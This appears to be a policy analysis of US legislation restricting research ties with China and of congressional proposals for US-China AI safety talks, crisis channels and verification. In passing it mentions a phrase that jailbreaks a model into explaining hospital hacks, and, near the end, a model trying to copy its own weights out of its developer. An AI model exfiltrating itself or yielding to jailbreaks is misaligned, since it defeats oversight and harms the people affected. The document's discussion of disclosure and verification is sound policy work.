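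Those meetings show that Beijing will talk while under export controls, but not that it would accept inspections of its data centers or share details of a serious accident, which would require far more trust. Withholding chips and model outputs is more likely to obstruct that kind of cooperation than to prevent a meeting between leaders, especially if Beijing thinks that anything it reveals will help Washington write the next set of controls.

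## Limits on joint research, and what they mean for sharing safety work

Congress began restricting scientific work with China years before it worried about AI chips. The oldest rule, from 2011, applies mainly to NASA. Newer proposals would cover anyone with a federal research grant, and a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would cover every American who works on AI. None has a specific exception for AI safety research.

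### The Wolf Amendment

The 2011 spending law forbids NASA to spend money on working "bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law specifically allows it. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, got the provision into the law. NASA writes the same funding restriction into its grants, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). NASA also may not host official visitors from China. Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011) reports that NASA suspended its only active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on geodynamics, and its joint working groups with the Chinese space agency.

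Congress later added an exception. According to a bill that restates the amendment, the agency must consult the FBI and then certify that an activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology or data that matters for national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to have directly taken part in human rights violations.

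Mike Gold, who chaired a federal advisory committee on commercial space transportation, argued that the Wolf Amendment is not a prohibition, according to The Space Review. The same article says cooperation has been limited to areas like aviation and Earth science, and Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes it as stalled in practice. An official who certifies "no risk" takes the blame if anything leaks and gets little credit if the project goes well, so one would expect few people to use this legal route.

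The amendment matters for AI because it also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which helps set AI policy. In May 2011, weeks after the ban took effect, the office's director met Chinese officials. Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. Nobody has settled that dispute, so an OSTP official planning a joint AI safety program with Beijing would be wise to get the certification first. Meetings of many countries are easier because the ban covers only bilateral work.

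Congress renewed the amendment in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. In May, John Moolenaar released a report on weaknesses in how NASA enforces the amendment, which the House Select Committee on China announced in *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA’s Research Security* (2026).

### The reports on universities

Moolenaar's committee has also investigated universities. In September 2024, it and the Republicans on the House education committee published *CCP on the Quad*, which counted nearly 9,000 papers that researchers with American defense or intelligence funding had written with Chinese co-authors. The report criticized joint institutes run by American and Chinese universities. That month, Georgia Tech announced it would leave its joint institute in Shenzhen. A year later, Moolenaar and Tim Walberg, the education committee's chairman,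 argued in a second report that such institutes were still helping China's military, according to the House Select Committee on China's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025).

A count of joint papers shows how common collaboration is, but not what the Chinese military gained from it. Anyone in China can read a published paper without having helped to write it. The better reason for concern is that collaborators learn things that never get into the paper, such as which approaches failed.

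### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar turned these findings into the SAFE Research Act, which the House passed in September 2025 as part of its version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill. The act, included in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would have stopped federal agencies from funding a university researcher's science and engineering work if the researcher or a collaborator had been affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" at any time in the previous five years.

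Both terms are very broad. An affiliation could be a guest professorship. A hostile foreign entity could be one on any of a dozen government lists, or one that works on critical technologies and is subject to Beijing's "jurisdiction or influence". Most serious Chinese AI labs would fit the second description. Collaborators included anyone in China who had written a paper with the researcher or been formally advised by the researcher as a graduate student.

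Researchers could keep their eligibility if the affiliation ended within 90 days of the bill becoming law. On a strict reading, this exception would not have helped an American whose co-author worked at a listed Chinese university, because the affiliation was the co-author's job, which the American could not end.

The bill had three other main requirements:

- Applicants had to disclose five years of Chinese collaborators, funding, conferences and travel.
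- For five years after a grant ended, researchers needed written permission from a senior official to share unpublished results or expertise from it with a hostile foreign entity.
- A university that kept a partnership with such an entity would lose its Pentagon funding.

Agencies could waive the funding bans case by case for national security reasons. The bill set no fines or prison terms, but losing federal funding can end a scientist's career.

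BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cited a new study of 8,575 tumors by researchers at the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities as an example of what the bill would bar. The example may not fit, because the bill covered grants to university researchers and the institute employs its own scientists, but the bill would have applied to a university team doing the same work.

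The Senate had not included the measure in its defense bill, according to COSSA's *ICYMI*. University associations called its definitions "enormously broad" in a letter quoted by AIP. Negotiators dropped the measure in December 2025, McKenzie (2025) reported in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*. For one more year, they kept a narrower limit on Pentagon grants for fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions, though the department can waive it. The Association of American Universities says it had asked for this limit, so the universities did not oppose every restriction.

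### The replacement bill and the agencies

In May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks tried again with a simpler bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or SIRA Act. It would bar anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with an entity on a US government restricted list, or with an individual associated with such an entity. Collaboration includes writing papers together, sharing data and exchanging results. The bill has no five-year lookback and does not restrict what researchers do with other funding. An agency head could grant a waiver for national security, or for a "clearly defined scientific, public health, or national security purpose" that the researchers could not reasonably achieve otherwise.

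The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June draft for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, would add exceptions for publicly available material and for papers with at least 25 authors or ten institutions. *Moolenaar Votes to Empower American Military and Support Servicemembers*, from Representative Moolenaar's office, lists three adopted amendments, and the research ban is not among them. In October, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act.

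Federal agencies have moved faster. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, announced in July that it would bar the use of its grants for work with restricted entities. Rebecca Kaiser, its research security chief, said the rule would take effect in 2027, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* describes the policy as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. But the House Select Committee on China describes a ban on collaborating on research that NSF funds. Under that description, scientists could still work with Chinese colleagues on other projects, but senior staff on NSF grants could not take positions or research support from restricted institutions.

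The Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). On October 19 the House Select Committee on China welcomed the resulting end of more than 80 collaborations. Much of what Moolenaar wants is therefore happening without a statute, though a later administration could reverse it.

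### Hawley's bill to cut AI ties

Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on January 29, 2025, just after the release of DeepSeek's R1. The bill goes much further than the grant rules because it would make ordinary research illegal, regardless of who funds it.

The bill would bar Americans from intentionally doing AI research or development in China, or anywhere else with a Chinese university, laboratory or company. It would also bar them from intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from these institutions. It would separately ban trade in any technology or intellectual property from either country that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities. The bill defines AI so broadly that the term might include a spreadsheet that helps someone make a decision.

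*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the research ban as applying to American companies that work in China or with Chinese companies. The bill itself also covers American and Chinese universities and individuals.

A university or company that broke the research ban could pay up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would also lose their federal grants and contracts and be ineligible for federal aid for five years. The government could also sue for three times its losses. Willful violations of the trade ban would carry the existing criminal penalties for export offenses, including up to 20 years in prison. A scientist with a green card who was convicted under the research ban could be deported, because the conviction would count as an aggravated felony.

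The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as proposed. It will expire on January 3. Congress has adopted a milder version of the bill's ban on investing in certain Chinese AI companies, as investment limits in the fiscal 2026 defense law.

### Four ways of sharing safety work

None of the three bills has become law, so no court or agency has had to apply them to AI safety. The answers below are therefore an interpretation of the bills' wording.

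Current export rules leave scientists fairly free to share their work. The Commerce Department does not control information that anyone can get, such as a paper on a website or a talk at an open conference. It also does not control the results of fundamental research, meaning work that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on. Sharing other unpublished technical information can count as an export, even in conversation. Most of this information can still go to China without a license, unless it appears on Commerce's control list or the recipient is on the Entity List. The Entity List includes Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and universities with military ties, such as Beihang in Beijing.

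| Action | Export rules now | SAFE Research Act | SIRA Act | Hawley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an alignment paper | Lawful | Lawful, but some Chinese co-authors would cost the American grants | Lawful, but not with grant money if a co-author is at a listed institution | Unclear alone, banned with a co-author at a Chinese institution |
| Hold a private workshop | Usually lawful | Permission needed to share unpublished results of a past grant | No grant money if a listed institution takes part | Banned if Americans share AI research |
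| Hand over a dangerous-capability test | Depends on the contents and the recipient | Permission needed if it came from a past grant | Waiver needed if it is grant work for a listed recipient | Banned |
| Warn a developer of a flaw | Usually lawful, doubtful if the developer is listed | Permission needed if the finding came from a past grant | Waiver needed if it is grant work for a listed developer | Probably banned |

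The SAFE and SIRA columns apply only to researchers with federal funding. Neither bill would stop an OpenAI or Anthropic employee who had none.

An alignment paper describes ways to make an AI system do what its developers intend. Publishing one carries the least legal risk of the four actions, because the SAFE Research Act restricts only unpublished results and the June draft of the SIRA ban expressly exempts public material. Hawley's bill has no such exemption. A paper is intellectual property and might contribute to AI capabilities, so a prosecutor could call posting it online an export to China. The author could reply that publishing to the whole world is not a transfer "directly" to China. The research ban uses that word but the trade ban does not, so the reply is weaker against the trade ban.

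Suppose American and Chinese researchers meet privately in Singapore to compare ways of detecting deception in AI models. The Americans can discuss results they intend to publish, but a company employee who explained an unpublished, proprietary method to someone from Beihang might need a license. Under Hawley's bill, the Americans could break the law just by describing their research. Because the bill also covers transfers "from" Chinese institutions, they might also break it by passing the Chinese researchers' findings to colleagues at home.

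A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can help with something like building a biological weapon or breaking into a network. Developers often keep the questions private so that models cannot train on them. A list of questions may be harmless, but an answer key with detailed laboratory methods or working attack code could fall under export controls. Under the SAFE Research Act, a whole university would have lost Pentagon funding for certain partnerships, including a formal agreement to give a hostile foreign entity access to "data, models, software."

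These bills handle warnings to developers worst. An academic might discover a phrase that makes a Chinese model explain how to attack a hospital's computers. The responsible course is to tell the developer privately and publish after the problem is fixed. If the finding came from a past grant, the SAFE Research Act would have required an official's written approval before the private warning, with no deadline for a decision. The Act would have let the academic publish the phrase without approval, though attackers would then have learned it as soon as the developer did.

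Existing law poses a milder version of this problem. A short note telling Z.ai that its safeguards fail is unlikely to need a license, but detailed, unpublished instructions for fixing them might, because the export rules can cover information for repairing a product.

### The case for restrictions

Supporters of the limits point to China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* argues that the Chinese Communist Party's policies have long encouraged the use of foreign universities and researchers to speed up military development. An American researcher can't check what happens to a method after a Chinese colleague takes it home, and the colleague may not be able to either.

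Moolenaar has also published evidence that some scientists hid their ties to China. The House Select Committee on China released more than 700 pages of NSF investigators' records with its *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The records cover undisclosed jobs, pay from Chinese institutions and recruitment programs. They strongly support checking disclosures and punishing people who lie, but they are weaker evidence for banning disclosed collaboration, since the investigators were enforcing existing rules.

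Supporters of the limits have another good argument when the research is on AI safety, because safety methods can make models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, partly as safety work. OpenAI later used the approach to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT. Better control makes a model more useful to anyone who has a task for it, including an army.

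But this argument doesn't apply equally to the four cases. A workshop on training methods might well help a Chinese lab build a better model. A capability test is riskier than it looks, because a developer could use it to measure progress toward a dangerous ability as easily as to avoid one. A warning about a flaw does very little for the developer beyond letting it fix the flaw.

### What the restrictions could cost

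The United States relies heavily on researchers from China. The think tank MacroPolo found that people with first degrees from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with American first degrees. A rule that penalizes scientists for their former students and co-authors in China would affect this group most, since they are the most likely to have them. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that Hawley's bill could hurt the American technical lead it was meant to protect.

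The Asian American Scholar Forum, in its *AASF Letter on the SAFE Research Act* (2025), asked Congress to drop the bill, arguing that it would harm Asian American researchers. The forum's fear has a basis in the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors charged several academics of Chinese descent over their ties to China, then lost or abandoned some of the cases. They dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after his arrest. Moolenaar has said that the country values Chinese Americans' contributions to science, but the SAFE Research Act would have put many Chinese American researchers under more suspicion than their colleagues.

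Democrats on the Select Committee share the aim of protecting research. AIP's *The Week of July 20, 2026* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna blamed the administration's cuts for weakening that effort, as NSF's research security office had shrunk from ten staff members to five since late 2024. The shortage would also affect any system of waivers, because staff would have to review the applications.

Delay would be especially harmful to safety work. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks. An American who found a serious flaw could have done the most good by reporting it before the release, and a waiver that took a month would have come too late. Americans have a direct interest in getting such flaws fixed, since their companies build products on Chinese models and criminals anywhere can download them. Some House Democrats have asked for more contact between the two countries'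 researchers, which the broader bills would make harder.

Congress could deal with much of this by writing a standing exception for flaw reports and their fixes, and requiring researchers to send a copy to CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Export law has a precedent. After Huawei joined the Entity List in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could still discuss technical standards in meetings that Huawei attended, and some stayed away. The Commerce Department then exempted certain exchanges for standards work from its license requirements. An exception for workshops and capability tests would be harder to write, because the same material can help a developer make a model safer or more dangerous.

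## Talks and agreements with Beijing on shared AI risks

Members of Congress who want to talk to China about AI often have very different goals for the talks. Some would be satisfied if officials met regularly, while others want both countries to stop building more powerful models. Many supporters of talks also want to keep China from getting American technology. George Whitesides, for example, sponsors a bill to help American companies resist distillation and signed a September 2026 letter calling for AI diplomacy with Beijing.

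Their requests fall into five groups, listed here roughly from the least demanding to the most:

- an exchange of views, in which officials discuss the dangers they see and promise nothing
- a crisis channel, through which each government can warn the other about an AI incident
- contact between researchers, who would compare ways of testing and controlling AI systems
- agreed standards for building and testing AI, with some way to verify that both sides follow them
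- a mutual pause, in which both countries stop developing their most advanced systems for a time.

An argument against one kind of talks or agreement may be weak against another. For example, the concern that China could cheat applies much more to a pause than to a meeting.

### What the National Security Commission on AI advised

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. The report recommended more diplomacy with Beijing than the USCC did when it called for a race to AGI three years later. The report also recommended keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and the commission is mostly remembered for its warning that the country was unprepared to compete with China.

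The commission wanted a regular, high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies. The two governments would look for problems to work on together, such as climate change and disaster relief, and American officials would also object there to particular Chinese uses of technology. The commission also wanted talks about how AI could make a military crisis harder to control. For instance, if both sides let automated systems respond to each other, a small clash could grow before commanders understood what was happening.

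It also advised Washington to state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China for the same commitment. Biden and Xi agreed on this principle in November 2024.

The commissioners opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons because they doubted that anyone could verify compliance and expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. They wanted the government to develop technical means of verification so that it could consider agreements on AI weapons later. Members of Congress who disagree about talks today often disagree about whether to negotiate while verification technology is still immature or wait until it works.

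### Geneva, a hearing and a visit to Beijing

The Biden administration held one round of government talks on AI with China, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides published separate accounts. The USCC later complained that such talks were "surface-level," which is a fair description of a one-day exchange of views. The agreement on nuclear weapons came six months after the Geneva meeting, though outsiders cannot tell whether the meeting helped produce it.

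The Select Committee's hearing of June 25, 2025, at which John Moolenaar declared a new Cold War, was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead." But some members asked about a danger that a U.S. lead would not remove. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and leave the whole world to deal with it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that the United States needed to win the race and also get safety right.

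If Tokuda's worry is justified, Americans have a direct interest in how carefully Chinese labs work, because building a better model first does not protect anyone from an accident at a Chinese lab. Most later calls for talks rely on this premise.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's top Democrat, announced at the hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He said that nobody should release a system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe.

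Congress could apply that rule to American developers and anyone selling AI in the United States, but it could not stop a lab in Hangzhou from training an unsafe system or publishing its weights. The result Krishnamoorthi described would require China to adopt a similar rule, which the United States would probably have to negotiate. An American law would give negotiators something to offer, since it is awkward to ask Beijing for restrictions that American companies do not face. Krishnamoorthi gave up his House seat to run for the Senate, so another member would have to sponsor the bill in the next House.

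In September 2025 Adam Smith of Washington, the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, led the first House delegation to China since 2019. Democrats Ro Khanna and Chrissy Houlahan and Republican Michael Baumgartner went with him. They met Premier Li Qiang and the defense minister, Dong Jun. Smith argued that it was dangerous for two nuclear powers with fast-changing militaries not to talk regularly about their capabilities and intentions, and wanted those talks to cover AI.

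Smith was concerned about miscalculation by armed forces, and Tokuda about an AI system that no government controls. Military officers can do a lot to prevent miscalculation by explaining what their systems do and answering when the other side calls, but dealing with an uncontrolled AI system also requires the involvement of the companies that train the models.

### The Beijing summit and Bernie Sanders

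Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 made AI talks a practical question for Congress. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations planned a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful AI models away from dangerous groups. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want to "stifle innovation." According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, he also thought an AI safety protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead.

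Agreeing to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists is harder for the two governments than it sounds, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Once Zhipu released GLM-5.3 that summer, anyone could download a capable hacking model. Beijing could do what Bessent wanted only by restricting open-weight releases, which have won its companies customers around the world.

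Reactions in the Senate did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supported a dialogue to reach "some kind of international agreement" on the limits. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner," and expected intellectual property theft.

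Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted more than any of them. MeriTalk reports that he proposed sharing technical information, setting safety standards for models and agreeing on "AI redlines," things neither country would let AI do. He also raised the possibility of restricting superintelligent systems that people could not control, and compared such an agreement to nuclear arms treaties.

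By September, Sanders was urging Trump and Xi to use their next summit to negotiate an agreement to stop AI development, the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had just expressed support for slowing down, which Sanders called insufficient. The executives' support weakened the objection that American industry would never accept a pause. But competing companies also have reason to endorse a slowdown in general while waiting for someone else to go first.

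### The House letter

The September summit in Washington produced the most detailed requests so far. On September 18 Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs sent a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent, with 26 more Democrats as signers. They wanted the talks to begin at the following week's meetings and to continue afterward. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, the letter set four aims:

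- establish shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety
- set up a standing crisis channel for emergencies and for reporting "anomalous events"
- address the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- help American and Chinese researchers talk to each other about safety and risks.

One of the 29 signers, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents Washington, D.C., and cannot vote on the House floor. The other 28 made up about 13% of voting House Democrats. They include Meeks, who is set to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee.

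The members named engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on infrastructure as dangers, and pointed out that people can misuse a model far from where its developers trained it. They wrote that the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another" of AI risks. Of their four aims, the crisis channel addresses this gap most directly.

The proposal to report anomalous events goes further than a hotline, which is useful once both governments know that something has gone wrong. Each government would tell a rival about strange behavior in its AI systems before anyone knows whether it is serious. That could give the other country time to check its own systems for the same fault. But it would also reveal weaknesses, so each side would be tempted to report only what it had already fixed.

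The four aims include shared standards but no way to verify compliance, so the standards would work mostly as statements of good practice. They could still be useful if labs in both countries wanted to follow them.

Other House Democrats also appealed to Trump that month. All eleven Democrats on the Select Committee urged him to raise AI with Xi. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who also signed the Meeks letter, circulated another letter asking Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules, as Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. An agreement among many countries would cover more developers, but it would take longer to negotiate and would achieve little if China stayed out.

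### The Senate letter and the pause

On September 23, the day before the planned summit, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump. They made up about 36% of the 47-member Democratic caucus, a much larger share than in the House. They included Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee.

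The senators asked for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their text, which lists four subjects for the talks: standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms."

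Those excerpts do not mention a pause, but two news accounts do. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, as part of efforts to keep AI from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of a *Politico* exclusive, describes the request as a mutual slowdown or even a temporary pause. Asking Trump to consider a pause is weaker than calling for one, as Sanders did, because senators could sign such a request without having decided whether they support a pause.

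According to IANS, the senators also wrote that Congress and the companies should keep working on domestic safeguards during the negotiations. This was meant to answer the objection that waiting for China would become an excuse to do nothing at home. The senators considered both countries' existing rules inadequate. Testing advanced models before release was voluntary for American developers. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, though they were unsure how consistently it enforced those rules.

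The table shows who had asked for what by the end of September.

| Request | Who asked |
|---|---|
| Exchange of views | National Security Commission on AI, Smith, both groups of letter signers |
| Crisis channel | The 29 House Democrats |
| Contact between researchers | The 29 House Democrats; Sanders proposed sharing technical information |
| Agreed standards | The 17 senators, with verification; the House signers and Sanders also wanted standards |
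| Mutual pause | Sanders; the 17 senators asked Trump to consider it |

No Republican signed either letter, perhaps partly because the letters were from Democrats pressing a Republican president six weeks before an election.

### A Republican test for negotiations

Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, wrote to five senior officials on May 13, during the Beijing trip. He called it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with China but dismissed the idea of a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty as naive. His office reproduced the letter in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026).

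Banks wrote that it was still an open question whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, and that superintelligence might pose risks that current science cannot handle. Sanders would agree with much of this, but the two disagree about how far to trust a promise from China.

His test for choosing subjects is whether the United States would benefit from adopting a policy alone, even if China might cheat. If so, it makes sense to ask China to do the same. Protecting model weights from theft would pass, because American companies gain from better security whatever Chinese companies do. Keeping nuclear decisions in human hands would pass too. A pause would fail unless the United States wanted to stop whatever China did.

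Banks' test is a good way to find safe subjects for a first agreement, since the United States loses little if China breaks its word. But it excludes agreements in which each side accepts a limit only because the other does, and those are the ones that most need negotiation. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles, which neither would have done alone. The test is sensible when nobody can check compliance, but it is too strict for agreements that inspectors can verify.

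The test also depends on what a member thinks is good for the United States. Banks wrote that America must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, because such systems could make rapid, self-reinforcing progress. In a November letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, instead proposed considering a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement," or AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. A ban would pass Banks' test if it made the United States safer even while China kept developing such systems. Banks would presumably say that it wouldn't, because China would build them first.

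### Whether China would keep its word

The main objection to any agreement is that China would break it. Banks cited the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception and non-compliance." Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, said at a Brookings Institution event in May that China had been "caught red handed" distilling American models and that the United States needed to hold it accountable, according to MeriTalk.

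The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking offers evidence for both sides of this debate. Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through cyberattacks. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although some of the decline had started earlier. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. It may have reduced hacking for a few years, which was worthwhile, but relaxing defenses because of it would have been a mistake.

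An agreement on AI safety differs from one on trade secrets because a country that trains a model it cannot control may be the first to suffer from it, while a country that steals trade secrets benefits and the victim is harmed. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, made this argument on November 5, two days after the midterms. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

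Walkinshaw is right about accidents, and his reasoning also covers attacks by criminals, but not the military advantages of AI, where one country's gain can be the other's loss. It also depends on both governments recognizing the danger. A government that thinks its rival is exaggerating the risks to slow it down has no reason to take extra precautions. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem.

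Beijing also has reason to doubt American promises. A president can usually abandon an agreement that the Senate has not ratified, as Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal that the Obama administration had helped negotiate. China might hesitate to accept lasting limits on its AI in return for a commitment that the next American president could abandon.

### Whether talks would leak knowledge or slow America down

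Blumenthal's fear of intellectual property theft applies more to some kinds of talks than others. Officials can agree on who answers a hotline without revealing how an American model works. But if researchers compared training methods, the Chinese participants might well learn something useful. Joint testing is risky too, because a detailed test result can show a developer how to make a model more dangerous. Semafor noted that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. Washington could talk to Beijing without reversing that refusal.

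Supporters also say that Washington would gain information from talks. Former officials whom Chow (2026) interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* argued that talks could reveal Beijing's advances and weaknesses. The USCC presumes that China is hiding its most advanced work. If so, American officials have much to learn. Chinese negotiators might mislead them, but even a misleading answer can be informative if intelligence agencies can compare it with other evidence.

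People who fear that talks with Beijing would slow America down are mostly worried about standards or a pause. An exchange of views would occupy officials, not developers. Required tests could delay a release by weeks or months, although American companies might welcome them if Chinese competitors faced the same delay.

If both countries kept to a pause, the United States would keep its lead, which is one reason Beijing might refuse. But China could erase that lead by cheating. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, so a secret Chinese program that kept advancing at the same pace could catch up during an American pause of about that length. A shorter pause would be less dangerous but would give safety researchers less time.

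Just before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that the United States was ahead in AI and that he would not stifle its development, according to Enikos. He also dismissed the idea of a global body to govern AI. He directly rejected a pause but did not rule out a hotline or regular meetings.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China Center quoted by MeriTalk, wrote that practical steps on shared risks do not require broad trust or strategic alignment, and that the US and China could keep competing hard. Gina Raimondo, who tightened chip controls as Biden's commerce secretary, similarly argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) for outcompeting China on the technology while working with it on the risks.

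### What inspectors would have to check

Banks also objected that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The 17 senators had already addressed this kind of doubt by pointing to Washington's agreements with Moscow, which included ways to verify compliance. That precedent shows that hostile governments can agree to inspections, but not that inspections of AI would work.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles were. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also let each country station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Satellite images can reveal a large data center from its size, power lines and cooling equipment, but they don't show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or recommending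 videos. Once training is finished, someone can copy the model onto a few drives.

The treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then ran an enormous secret program to make such weapons, which stayed largely hidden until scientists defected. Dangerous AI work could be hidden in a similar way, because the same computers can do harmless and dangerous work, just as the same laboratories can in biology.

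Inspectors would need to check different things under different agreements. To verify a testing standard, they could question a model through an ordinary connection and compare its answers with the developer's report, without access to the weights. They would also need to confirm that this was the model the developer actually uses. To verify a pause, they would need to find any training run above a certain size, including undeclared ones.

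Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a method for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has four main steps:

1. Governments keep track of who owns large numbers of advanced chips.
2. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings it used.
4. Inspectors repeat small parts of the recorded training and check that the results match the snapshots.

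A developer that secretly trained a large model would have snapshots it could not explain. But the method requires trustworthy software or hardware on the chips, and millions of existing chips lack it. A limit based on computing power would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation.

American chip controls also give China reasons not to declare its computing power honestly. It would have to reveal chips that its companies had smuggled, and Washington could use that list to find the smugglers. Washington could also use a list of Chinese-made chips to design new controls. Negotiators might solve this with an amnesty for declared chips, or by giving the records to inspectors who could report only violations of the agreement. It would be hard to persuade members of Congress who want smugglers punished to accept either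 solution.

The Chip Security Act would require location tracking, which could help with the first of Shavit's steps, but only for American chips. Beijing is unlikely to trust a system that Washington designed to enforce export controls, so the two countries would probably have to develop the equipment together or let each side examine it thoroughly.

Verification is therefore not yet good enough to support a long pause, though it may be adequate for narrower agreements. The National Security Commission on AI called for research on verification in 2021, and the senators were still asking for technical work in 2026. This research passes Banks' test, because better ways of checking what a data center is doing would help the United States enforce its own rules even if China never signed anything.

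### What Trump and Xi agreed

The September summit produced a dialogue and the outline of a crisis channel. According to a White House fact sheet released on September 25, the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems smarter than people.

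They also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." Bessent had focused on this in meetings with Chinese officials the previous weekend. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Those details will decide whether the channel is useful. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, even though the phone line worked. Another problem with AI is that a company will usually know about an incident before its government does. In May, Banks asked the administration whether developers should have to report events such as a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company. Without such a rule, Washington might have nothing to pass on.

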